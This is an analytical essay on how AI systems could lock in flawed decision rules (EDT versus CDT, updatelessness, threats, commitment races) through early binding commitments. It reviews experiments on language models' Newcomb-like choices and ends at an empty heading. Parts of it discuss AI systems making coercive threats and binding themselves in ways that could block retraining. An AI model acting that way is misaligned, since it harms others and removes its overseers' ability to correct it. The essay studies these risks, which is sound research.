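# Early Commitments and the Lock-In of Flawed Decision Rules in AI Systems

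## Decision theories, commitments and threats

A decision theory is a rule for identifying the rational option, given an agent's beliefs and goals. Philosophers have proposed several, which all give the same answer in most everyday choices. They give different answers when someone else can predict what the agent will do, or when the agent's choice is evidence about facts it cannot influence. People rarely deal with reliable predictors of their behaviour. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that AI systems might do so often, because other agents can copy or inspect a system's source code or its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

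So an AI system could begin with a poor way of deciding in these situations. It might, for example, give in to every threat, or make threats that end badly for everybody. The flaw might go away as the system grew more capable and thought harder about how it decides. But before then, the system or its developers might have made a binding commitment, or rewritten part of the system, in a way that keeps the flaw in place. Lock-in means that a way of deciding persists even though the agent, after further thought, would have changed it if it could. Two standard examples, Newcomb's problem and the game of Chicken, are enough to introduce the main terms.

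### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and also knows that the predictor has been right in 99% of past cases.

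| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers find the million 99 times in 100, so they average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxers find the opaque box empty 99 times in 100, so they average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. An agent that follows it treats its own choice as evidence. It would put the probability of a full box at 99% if it learned that it was about to one-box, and at 1% if it learned that it was about to two-box. Its expected takings from the two choices are then the two averages above, so it one-boxes. With these sums, an EDT agent expects more from one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of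 the time.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and the agent cannot change that now. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the million is there. The expected payoff is *p* × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for two-boxing. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. In the notation of MacDermott and colleagues, the EDT agent maximises E[U | D = d], the expected utility given that its decision is d, while the CDT agent maximises E[U | do(D = d)]. The "do" denotes an outside intervention that sets the act, removing its connection with whatever trait of the agent the predictor had detected.

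Defenders of one-boxing rest much of their case on the fact that EDT agents nearly always leave Newcomb's problem as millionaires and CDT agents almost never do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists reply that the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. A two-boxer who finds an empty box would have left with nothing if she had not taken the $1,000.

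The dispute is still open. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends two-boxing in concrete versions of the problem, except when the predictor works by simulating the agent's thinking. On a functionalist view of consciousness, under which the right computation is enough for a mind, the agent cannot tell whether it is the real participant or the simulated one. Its choice may then cause the predictor to fill the box, and on that argument CDT and EDT both favour taking one box. Lock-in is a concern however the debate is resolved, because an agent could get stuck with whichever rule is mistaken.

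### Transparent boxes and updateless agents

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see what is in both boxes. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing that it is full.

Suppose the agent looks and sees the million. An EDT agent takes both boxes, because its choice gives no further evidence about the contents and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. A CDT agent also takes both, because its choice cannot change the contents. But an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million rarely sees it. In 99% of cases the predictor has foreseen the choice and left the box empty, so both kinds of agent average $11,000.

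An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint, even after learning more. A policy is a plan that specifies an act for each thing the agent might observe. The best plan before seeing the boxes is to take one box if the million is there and both if it is not. An agent with that plan averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. But when it sees the million, it must take only that box and leave behind $1,000 it could also have taken.

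| Agent | Second box opaque | Both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | takes both; averages $11,000 | takes both; averages $11,000 |
| EDT | takes one; averages $990,000 | takes both; averages $11,000 |
| Updateless | takes one; averages $990,000 | takes one if it is full; averages $990,010 |

Updatelessness is a property that either CDT or EDT can have. In the classification that MacDermott and colleagues give, updateless CDT and updateless EDT both one-box in both versions of Newcomb's problem. An updateless agent evaluates whole policies instead of single acts, and it does so without taking its present observation into account. The second condition is needed because an agent that compares policies after updating on seeing the full box will still pick one that has it two-box.

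An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best according to its prior, the probabilities it assigned before seeing the evidence. If the prior is bad, the agent keeps carrying out a bad plan unless it has some way to revise it. In open-minded updatelessness, for example, the agent reconsiders once it conceives of possibilities it had missed.

Before the prediction, CDT and EDT agents would both accept a way to bind themselves to one-boxing if they see a full box, because this would raise their average payoff from $11,000 to $990,010. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that causal decision theorists can similarly concede that, in the original problem, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational.

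### Chicken

Both players in Chicken have a stake in the result, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. The payoffs below follow *Open-minded updatelessness* by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one driver's payoffs.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
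|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve | −ε | −1 |

It is better to dare if the other driver swerves, and much better to swerve if the other driver dares. With ε at 0.5, daring is worth the risk only if the other driver's chance of daring is below about 5%.

Suppose one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other. He now faces a choice between −1 and −10, and he swerves. She gets 0, the best result in the game, by giving up an option. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes this as leaving the other party with the "last clear chance" to decide the outcome, a phrase he takes from accident law. The manoeuvre works only if the other driver sees it in time, can still turn, and responds to what he sees. If he has thrown out his own wheel a moment earlier, both get −10. The advantage of going first can lead to the situation described in *The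 Commitment Races problem*, where each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to.

Macé and colleagues consider a driver, Alice, whose opponent moves first but predicts perfectly how she will respond. If Alice would swerve on seeing him dare, he dares and she gets −1. If she would dare regardless, he swerves and she gets 0. This case has the same structure as the transparent boxes. Once the opponent has dared, swerving is better for Alice, but if she would not swerve, he never dares, provided he really does predict her and respond to that prediction. An updateless Alice can therefore get the benefit of a commitment without having to throw out her steering wheel or otherwise remove her options.

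### Commitments, threats and promises

A commitment makes a future act certain or nearly certain, even if the agent would later prefer not to do it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) divides commitment devices into "hard" ones, which remove options, and "soft" ones, which leave the options open but change the incentives, for instance through a penalty for backing out. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014) recommends making a commitment credible to an opponent by limiting one's choices in a way that is both observable and irreversible. A driver in a game of chicken who throws out her steering wheel unseen has made an irreversible commitment, but she gains nothing from it because the other driver doesn't know about it.

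Predicting what you will do does not commit you to doing it. A driver who says she will probably dare, because she always does, can still swerve. Some so-called threats are predictions of this kind. As Schelling notes, a firm that says it will cut its price if a competitor does is only reporting its own incentives if the cut would be in its interest anyway.

A threat, in the narrower sense that matters for lock-in, is a commitment or declared intention to do something harmful to both sides unless the other side complies. The threatener never wants to carry it out, but in Schelling's analysis he may well want to bind himself to doing so, because a threat that works never has to be fulfilled. A declared intention with no commitment behind it may be a bluff. A promise is a pledge to benefit the other side if it complies. Slantchev observes that the person making a promise loses something when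 it succeeds, whereas a threatener does so when the threat fails.

Commitments can be unconditional or conditional. The driver without a steering wheel has made an unconditional commitment, since she will dare whatever the other driver does. A conditional commitment depends on what others do or how events turn out. For example, a driver could install a device that detects the other car's course at the last instant and copies it, daring if the other driver dares and swerving if he swerves. An opponent who understands the device will swerve, because he would get −10 by daring and −ε by swerving. Both drivers then get −ε. This is a little worse for the device's owner than the 0 she could have had by throwing out the wheel, but better for her opponent than the −1 he would have had in that case.

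That device combines a threat with a promise. Carrying out the threat would lower its owner's payoff by 9, because she would crash for −10 when she could have swerved for −1, but she has to do so only if the opponent defies her. Keeping the promise lowers her payoff by ε, because she swerves when she could have dared for 0, and she has to do so every time the arrangement works. Dafoe and colleagues judge that a single agent will usually find conditional commitments much harder to construct than unconditional ones, probably because the agent has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. They also consider conditional commitments more powerful, since cooperation often needs precise promises or threats that an unconditional commitment to one act cannot provide.

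### Dispositions and reflection

Nothing so far requires an agent to know any decision theory. A disposition is a stable tendency to decide a certain way in a certain kind of situation, whether or not the agent can state the rule. Many people, for example, give in to whoever shouts loudest without having any view about bargaining.

A trained AI system can be in the same position. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn rewards. If a simple learner of this kind faces Newcomb's problem many times, with a predictor that closely tracks its habits, most of the rounds in which it takes one box will pay a million. It may well settle on one-boxing with no concept of causes, evidence or prediction. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports a similar experiment, in which basic, unmodified learning algorithms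 faced a version of Newcomb's problem and learned to act as the expected-utility solution requires. Their choice depended mostly on what the experimenters rewarded and how. These were small programs on a toy problem, so the result shows that a disposition can arise without a theory but is little evidence of which dispositions larger systems acquire.

Evidence about language models is harder to interpret. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines a technique for shifting a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its internal activity, and includes "one-box-tendency" among the behaviours. Its instructions include one to answer as someone who trusts the predictor and takes one box, and another to answer as someone who prefers guaranteed gains and takes both. A model that can do either on request is familiar with both positions, but this doesn't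 show which of them, if either, it would follow when something was at stake and it had not been assigned a role. Similarly, a model could write a competent essay in favour of EDT and then two-box.

Reflection is thinking through one's own decision rule and the arguments about it, with the power to change the rule. It can also extend to the prior, since Macé and colleagues allow that an early system's prior might be arbitrary or might come from principles that the system would not endorse on reflection. An agent does not meet this definition if it has never noticed its own disposition, or if it sees its mistake but cannot change what it will do. Commitments particularly threaten the power to change the rule. A driver who has thrown out her steering wheel can no longer turn the car, even if she realises before the cars meet that the other driver is asleep.

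## The argument that correction could come too late

An AI system could end up like the driver who realises her mistake too late only if it would eventually recognise the flaw in how it makes decisions. There are two accounts of whether growing competence would lead it to do so.

### Two accounts of how decision rules improve

On the capability-like account, good decision rules come with general competence. A bad rule makes an agent worse at achieving its goals, which creates pressure to correct it. An agent that gives in to every threat attracts more threats, so it has good reason to look for the cause of its losses. An agent that reads widely will come across arguments against its own rule. Developers who see a system lose money needlessly in negotiations will retrain it. The system doesn't have to care about decision theory, as long as it or its owner wants better results.

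On the value-like account, a decision rule is more like a goal, and becoming more capable does not by itself change an agent's goals. A chess program does not start to aim to lose as it gets stronger. Likewise, a more capable CDT agent is better at working out the causal effects of its acts, but it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It ends up with less money than the one-boxers, but it has made no mistake by its own standard.

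Losses correct a rule only if someone counts them as evidence against it. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) observes that many theorists hold strong opinions about which theory is best for Newcomb's problem without specifying an objective measure of performance, and then compares theories by the expected utility their followers obtain. A defender of causal decision theory could accept every figure and still deny that the comparison measures rationality.

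Neither account has to be right about every flaw. Giving in to whoever shouts loudest is a mistake by almost any standard. Even a CDT agent can see that its concessions cause more people to shout at it, so a competent agent would probably stop making them. Two-boxing, if it is a flaw, is much more likely to persist however capable the agent becomes.

### The premises of the lock-in argument

The worry about lock-in can be set out as follows.

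1. An AI system starts out with a flawed disposition for some kind of situation.
2. The system can bind itself to act on that disposition, or its developers can bind it.
3. The system or its developers have a reason to do this early, before much reflection has taken place.
4. The binding still holds after the system has come to see the flaw.
5. So the corrective pressure arrives too late to change what the system does.

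The conclusion needs the further assumption that somebody acts on the reason for binding early before any correction is made. Other reasons might outweigh it, or correction might be quick. The argument therefore describes a risk whose size depends on timing.

People who hold the capability-like account can grant that early systems will have flaws, but they are more likely to dispute that a system has good reason to commit early (premise 3), since an agent clever enough to make a credible commitment should also be clever enough to think first. Or they may doubt that the commitment would still bind the system after it recognised the flaw (premise 4), because a competent agent would include a way out. Both replies depend on competence being fairly even across domains. A system could be excellent at engineering and still have no experience of opponents who predict its behaviour. Neither reply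 covers the case where developers fix a system's policy on threats before deploying it, because the system's own good sense then comes too late to help.

The value-like account conflicts with the argument at a different point, premise 4, which assumes that the system will come to see the flaw. On this account it may never do so. The flaw then persists without any binding commitment, and "lock-in" is not strictly the right term, because free reflection would not have changed anything. The lock-in argument is therefore mostly a problem for people who were counting on the system to correct itself. Anyone who accepts the value-like account already expects the flaw to stay unless someone outside the system removes it. For them, a binding commitment matters mainly because it might make the system impossible to retrain.

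The remaining premises are also disputed. A causal decision theorist will deny that two-boxing is a flaw, but premise 1 requires only that some disposition of the system is flawed. Others doubt premise 2, that software can bind itself in a way that lasts. Whether it can depends on the means available.

### Acts, procedures and standards

A commitment could lock in a single act, a whole decision procedure, or the standards for judging procedures. These three cases differ a good deal in how much damage they do and in whether anyone would notice it.

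Suppose a system posts a large bond that it forfeits if it ever fails to retaliate against a certain kind of attack. This fixes how it will act in one kind of situation, but it can still revise the rest of its behaviour. If it later decides that the policy was foolish, it can say so, warn others, and try to prevent such attacks. The harm may still be severe if one occurs, but it is confined to that situation.

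Now suppose that the system rewrites itself to follow CDT in every decision and removes its own ability to undo the change. The rule then applies even in situations that nobody had in mind when the change was made. The system might still recognise good arguments against CDT, just as a person can know a habit is bad and still fail to break it. An outsider could learn of the problem by asking the system.

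Freezing the standards is worse in this respect, because the system would then find no problem to report. To judge a decision procedure, an agent needs views on what makes a belief reasonable, how to treat possibilities it has not thought of, and what counts as a good philosophical argument. These notions, which can be called "wisdom concepts", help determine what would count as a catastrophic mistake, and nobody can clearly verify that one view of them is more correct than another. A system that fixes its views of them can keep reflecting freely and will still conclude that nothing is wrong. The claim that it is locked in has to rest on the conclusions it would have reached if its standards had stayed open to revision.

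An agent cannot easily solve this problem by testing its standards against its past record of accurate forecasts and good results. It would use those same standards to judge which results were good, and whether success in forecasting the weather is any reason for confidence about, say, the behaviour of distant civilisations. It could ask copies of itself to think the matter over, but they would start from the same standards.

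This is also why people cannot simply leave such questions to later and wiser AI systems. The first systems given the questions will start from some attitude towards them, and that attitude will shape later systems. A developer can check that a system writes working code and can look for signs that it would try to seize power. But in areas where no test exists, it remains an open question whether a system that passes these checks also shares the attitudes that people would endorse after careful thought.

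There is some evidence of such a gap. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) note that current training relies heavily on plentiful data and reliable feedback, so models are typically worse at tasks without empirical or mathematical checks. Their index combines three tests of reasoning on such tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so models have been improving at this kind of reasoning.

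The largest part of the index also shows how hard it is to measure this kind of progress. It consists of 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts, and a model scores well if its ratings of the arguments match human ones. Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments herself. To check the ratings, four to six people independently rated roughly 50 arguments, and human raters agreed with each other more than they agreed with models. This is a sensible method when there is no answer key. But a model with a perfect score would have learned to judge arguments as a small group of researchers does, and the score would not reflect any blind spot those researchers shared.

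### A race between two rates

A toy model illustrates the role of timing, though nobody has measured the quantities in it. In the model, a system has a flawed disposition. Binding commitments that would lock in the flaw arrive at a constant rate *a*, and corrections arrive independently at a constant rate *b*. The flaw is locked in if a commitment arrives first and removed if a correction does.

If commitment happens at rate *a* and correction at rate *b*, the chance that neither has happened by time *t* is e^(−(*a*+*b*)*t*). The chance that commitment comes first and falls in the next short interval d*t* is *a* × e^(−(*a*+*b*)*t*) d*t*. Adding this up over all times gives *a*/(*a* + *b*), the chance that commitment comes before correction. With a commitment rate of 0.02 a month and a correction rate of 0.10 a month, that chance is 0.02/0.12, or 1 in 6.

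If growing capability speeds up both processes equally, this probability does not change. Tripling both rates gives 0.06/0.36, which is still 1 in 6, although the outcome arrives after an average of 2.8 months instead of 8.3. The same holds if the speed-up varies over time, as long as it always multiplies both rates by the same factor and one of the two events eventually happens.

| Change to the model | Chance that commitment comes first |
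|---|---|
| None (0.02 and 0.10 a month) | 17% |
| Both rates triple | 17% |
| Only the commitment rate doubles | 29% |
| Only the correction rate doubles | 9% |
| No correction is possible for the first 12 months | 34% |
| No commitment is possible for the first 12 months | 5% |

In the last two rows, the risk doubles if a system can bind itself a year before it can understand why it shouldn't, and falls by more than two-thirds if the system has a year to reflect before it can bind itself.

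So the capability-like account holds only if competence brings better decision rules faster than it brings ways to lock in the old ones. There is some reason to doubt this, because training works best on tasks with checkable results, such as drafting an enforceable contract or deleting a password. Seeing that the contract was unwise may take the kind of reasoning at which Cooper and colleagues find models weaker. On the other hand, a more capable system may also be better at foreseeing regret and so might commit less often, which would lower *a*.

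The model simplifies a good deal. It treats commitment as permanent and correction as complete, and it describes only one system. If ten systems each ran the same 1-in-6 risk independently, the chance that at least one would lock in its flaw would be about 84%. Real systems often share training data and designs, so their risks would not be independent, and they might well all lock in their flaws or all avoid doing so. On a strict value-like account, reflection contributes nothing to *b*, which leaves only retraining from outside.

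### How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

If the capability-like account is right, more capable models should make different and better decisions than less capable ones. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a dataset, now called DTBench, that researchers have used to test whether the decisions differ. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it contains 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decision gives evidence about how similar agents behave. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, for instance about what a given theory recommends. Random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model would recommend one-boxing, and have no correct answers.

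The 2024 result was a correlation. According to a summary in the 2026 forum post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, models that did better on the capability questions were more likely to one-box. So were models that scored higher on two general measures, the MMLU exam questions and the Chatbot Arena rankings.

Later models have continued the trend. In an informal test in June 2025, mentioned in the same post, every model chose one box. Anthropic reported in 2026 that, in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, greater capability was associated with attitudes more favourable to EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding. The capability questions now barely distinguish the best models, since Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, answers 98% of them correctly.

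This fits the capability-like account but falls well short of confirming it. The attitude questions have no answer key, so a drift towards EDT counts as improvement only for someone who already thinks EDT is better. Newer models may also have been trained on more text by people who favour one-boxing. Some of the questions also measure other things. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of that model's documentation, describes one in which a programmer asks an assistant to check her code, and the assistant notices that the code would produce an agent closer to CDT than to EDT. The model being tested must say whether the assistant has to warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" four times out of four, which the scoring counts as siding with CDT. But a model could easily think EDT correct and still see no duty to warn her.

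One-boxing doesn't prove that a model follows EDT either. The forum post also tested its models on the Smoking Lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. CDT recommends smoking, because abstaining would not remove the lesion. EDT, on a simple reading, recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. According to the post's title, the models took one box and also smoked. A consistent EDT agent might do both if it already knows how much it likes cigarettes, since its choice would then tell it nothing new about the lesion. An agent that follows some other theory might also do both, as might one that has learned the popular answer to each puzzle separately.

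Kundu and colleagues studied models' choices instead of their opinions by having nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled every decision ten times. An EDT agent should cooperate once the similarity is high enough, because its own cooperation is then evidence that the other player will cooperate. A CDT agent should defect at every level of similarity.

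Six of the nine models behaved roughly as EDT recommends, defecting at a similarity score of 0% and cooperating every time once the score passed a threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not control. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate climbed to 70% at a similarity of 80%, then fell back to zero as the similarity rose further, a pattern that neither theory recommends. In another test, Claude and Gemini responded even to similarity scores that the experimenters had based on random noise.

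These results bear most directly on the premise that systems start out with flawed dispositions. At 100% similarity, some current models cooperate and others defect, so if the question has a right answer, some of them are wrong. Claude Haiku's pattern looks like a flaw under any theory. The experiment provides weaker evidence about whether greater capability removes such flaws, because several of the models were small, cheap versions and the sample was not designed to compare weak systems with strong ones.

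Retraining is one of the corrective pressures in the capability-like account, but it does not always push in the direction the account's supporters expect. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. The experimenters told the model it was playing against a copy of itself. If both copies cooperated, each got one point, and if both defected, each got nothing. A lone defector got two points and the player it exploited lost one.

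The experimenters sampled 16 answers at a time, graded each one by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose eight of the 16 cooperate. Each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, for an average of −0.07. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, for an average of 1.07. Defectors score higher whatever the mix, so training strengthens defection until the whole group defects and earns nothing, although each would have earned a point if everyone had cooperated.

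After 70 steps of this, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory when asked in the abstract. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, each chose functional decision theory in all 100 of its samples. An agent following that theory chooses as if it were setting the output of the procedure it shares with its copies, so it would cooperate in this game.

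A causal decision theorist might say that the training corrected Kimi, and an evidential one that it spoiled Kimi. Either way, a short course of training on one narrow kind of game shifted the model's stated views on a foundational question without giving it any new argument. The experimenters point out that they chose the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, that commercial training is unlikely to resemble it closely, and that developers may be able to override the effect with further training. If they can, current models' views are still easy to change, for better or worse, as long as someone is able and willing to retrain them.

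## Why an agent would commit before it has thought

The lock-in argument depends on a system having a reason to commit early, but an agent acting alone usually has a reason to wait.

Suppose a traveller can choose between a mountain road, which takes one hour when clear and five after snow, and a motorway, which always takes two and a half. She puts the chance of snow at 50%. The mountain road would take three hours on average, so if she has to choose now, she takes the motorway. But if she can first read a free and accurate road report, she takes the mountain road when it is clear and the motorway otherwise, and her average falls to an hour and three-quarters. Even if the report could not have changed her mind, she would have lost nothing by reading it.

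The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally. Let *e* stand for the possible results of a free observation, and EU(act | *e*) for the expected utility of an act given one of those results. An agent that chooses now has to pick a single act for all the results, so it gets

max over acts of [ Σ P(*e*) × EU(act | *e*) ].

An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, so it gets

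Σ P(*e*) × [ max over acts of EU(act | *e*) ].

Looking first never lowers the agent's expected utility, because for each result the best act does at least as well as whatever the agent would have picked beforehand. It raises expected utility if the result has any chance of changing the decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

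An agent that binds itself before observing gives up this advantage, so a lone agent should by default keep its options open. Good's proof doesn't directly cover reflection, because it assumes an agent that has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. But an agent that doubts its own decision rule, and loses nothing by thinking about it, has much the same reason to think before it removes any options.

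### What a rival changes

Good's theorem holds only under certain conditions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, considers its conclusion clearly false as a claim about informed decisions in general. One condition, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out, is that the agent's acts do not change the probabilities of the states of the world. This holds in the traveller's case, because reading the road report doesn't affect whether it snows. It can fail when the agent faces a rival, who may act differently because of what he expects the agent to find out.

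This is the position of Alice, the driver whose opponent moves first and predicts how she will respond. She can see his move with perfect accuracy and no penalty for looking, but looking still leaves her worse off by 1, because he dares only when he expects her to look and adapt.

This also happens in games other than Chicken. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives general theorems on when a player's expected utility rises because she has less information. It also identifies cases in which all the players do better when they all know less.

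The exception is narrow. Alice does worse because her opponent can count on her to learn about his move and give way. She would lose nothing in this game by learning more about engineering, or about what she herself wants. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* accepts that the usual guarantees fail in games, but argues that agents can still expect substantial benefits from refining their own values, even in games of extreme conflict. So a system in a strategic setting has a reason to avoid some kinds of thinking about its rivals, but not to stop thinking altogether.

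### The commitment race

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo turned this exception into an argument about AI in *The Commitment Races problem*, an August 2019 forum post. It concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about, such as whether somebody created the situation out of malice. Kokotajlo calls these agents consequentialists, a narrower use of the word than in moral philosophy.

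A consequentialist agent will threaten someone whenever it expects the victim to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats, because once the other side has committed, yielding is its best remaining option. In Kokotajlo's terms, consequentialists are both bullies and cowards. Concern for reputation often hides this. A consequentialist schoolchild might refuse to hand over her lunch money because paying once would attract more bullies, but she would pay if the stakes were high enough or few others would hear of it.

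So when two of these agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other. Kokotajlo thinks this can happen even when they deal with each other repeatedly, and cites the folk theorem of game theory. According to that theorem, sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain a very wide range of outcomes by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. The theorem does not determine which outcome they reach. But if both players start by assuming that one of them will punish any departure from the arrangement she prefers, they get that arrangement.

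"First" here refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other, not to clock time. Suppose system A will make its demand on Monday and system B on Friday. On Sunday, A works out what B will demand and lowers its own demand to avoid a clash. A acts four days earlier, but B's commitment still counts as first because A took it into account without B having considered A.

Knowing more can therefore be a disadvantage. A very simple program might always demand 90% of whatever is available and take nothing if it is refused. A far more capable system that reads the program's code and cares only about consequences will settle for 10%. The program gets the better deal because it cannot understand its opponent.

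An agent can protect itself from this by committing before it has learned, or even thought hard, about what others will do, but it then knows least about whether the commitment is a good one. Kokotajlo compares the position to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both end up richer if they keep passing for a long time, but each would like to stop just before the other does. Similarly, a group of agents would benefit if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. Becoming updateless makes the problem worse, since Kokotajlo thinks it resembles making a great many commitments at once.

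Kokotajlo claims only that the race will make agents wait less than they otherwise should, not that they will ignore the benefits of waiting. He is not certain that the problem is a big one. One objection he considers is that an AI system gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would accept plenty of other bad arguments for acting hastily, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but would not count on it. The objection is weaker than it looks because the argument for committing has some merit, since an agent that commits first does better against a rival that really will respond by yielding.

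Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might make devastating threats or fight ruinous battles even though people rarely do. People are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but fortunately she could not make the threat fully credible. A program might be able to do so by altering its own code. It might also be harder to retaliate against than a person, and less deterred by harm to its reputation. Human restraint depends partly on enforcement, too. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it. Competing AI systems may or may not be subject to a similar authority.

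### Bargaining by letter

Economists studied the difficulty of making commitments for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1956) describes a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what the house is worth to him, so has no reason to believe him when he says that $16,000 is his limit. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $19,000 would then cost him $24,000 in total, which is more than it is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

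Schelling then imagines a culture in which any offer accompanied by the words "cross my heart" is absolutely binding. If both sides know what the house is worth to the other, whoever makes the first such offer wins. But suppose they have to bargain by letter, and an offer binds the writer as soon as he signs it. The buyer may sign an offer of $16,000 when the seller's signed offer of $19,000 is already in the post. The sale then fails, because each has committed to a price the other can no longer accept.

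When the seller and buyer commit by letter, signing first helps the seller only if the buyer learns of it before signing. If she signs on Monday and the buyer signs on Tuesday, before the post arrives, her earlier signature does her no good. Each must weigh the chance that the other has already signed. Schelling notes that a bargainer may also gain from being out of reach, provided the other side knows it, because nobody can deter him from committing with a message he will not receive.

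Vincent Crawford built a formal model of this struggle in 1982. Two bargainers announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each decides whether to stand firm or back down, knowing only how much it would itself lose by backing down. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford showed that the two can fail to agree, and that when large losses from backing down are improbable, every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own) carries some risk of failure. A plausible explanation is that when bargainers usually lose little by backing down, an ambitious demand seems to carry little risk, so both sides make one, and occasionally both find that they would lose too much by backing down.

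*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) gives more encouraging results under different assumptions. It lets bargainers try again after a failed round, and makes the penalty for backing down depend on how far a bargainer retreats. Suppose two bargainers are dividing a pie of size 1, and the first demands 0.7 while the second demands 0.6. If the second bargainer backs down, she gets the remaining 0.3, minus a penalty for retreating by 0.3. A penalty of 0.2 per unit leaves her with 0.24, and a penalty of 0.5 per unit leaves her with 0.15. If she values another round of talks at 0.2 and her opponent is standing firm, she will back down at the lower penalty and refuse at the higher one.

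Her opponent could have avoided the refusal by asking for less, since a moderate demand leaves the other side room to retreat. In Dutta's model, bargainers agree at once if they would drop any plan when another is better for both, even when the penalty for backing down becomes extremely high. Other equilibria involve delay, but only up to a limit. In some of these, the bargainers start with extreme demands and soften them over time.

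So the power to commit doesn't always produce conflict, even when commitments are strong. But the bargainers in this model know each other's payoffs and costs, and in equilibrium each has correct expectations about what the other will do. They can also try again after a failed round. An AI system that commits permanently before it knows who its rivals are might have none of these advantages.

*Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) studies players who can permanently remove some of their own options before they play, which slightly lowers their payoff. In certain games where the same outcome is best for everybody, the players reach that outcome without removing anything. If one player has already committed to an act, the other can respond to it and avoid the loss from committing. A player who leaves her options open shows that she expects the good outcome, since she could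 otherwise have forced it herself.

Chicken is different because each driver does best when the other gives way. Dutta and Ishii point out that the power to commit does not necessarily make outcomes more efficient in other games. They also describe earlier studies in which this power widened the range of possible equilibrium outcomes, and in which players could remove some of their options while keeping enough flexibility to deter an opponent. The economic literature therefore supports the claim that bargainers can have good reason to commit and sometimes commit to incompatible positions, but it gives much less support to the claim that they will usually do so.

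### How sure an agent has to be

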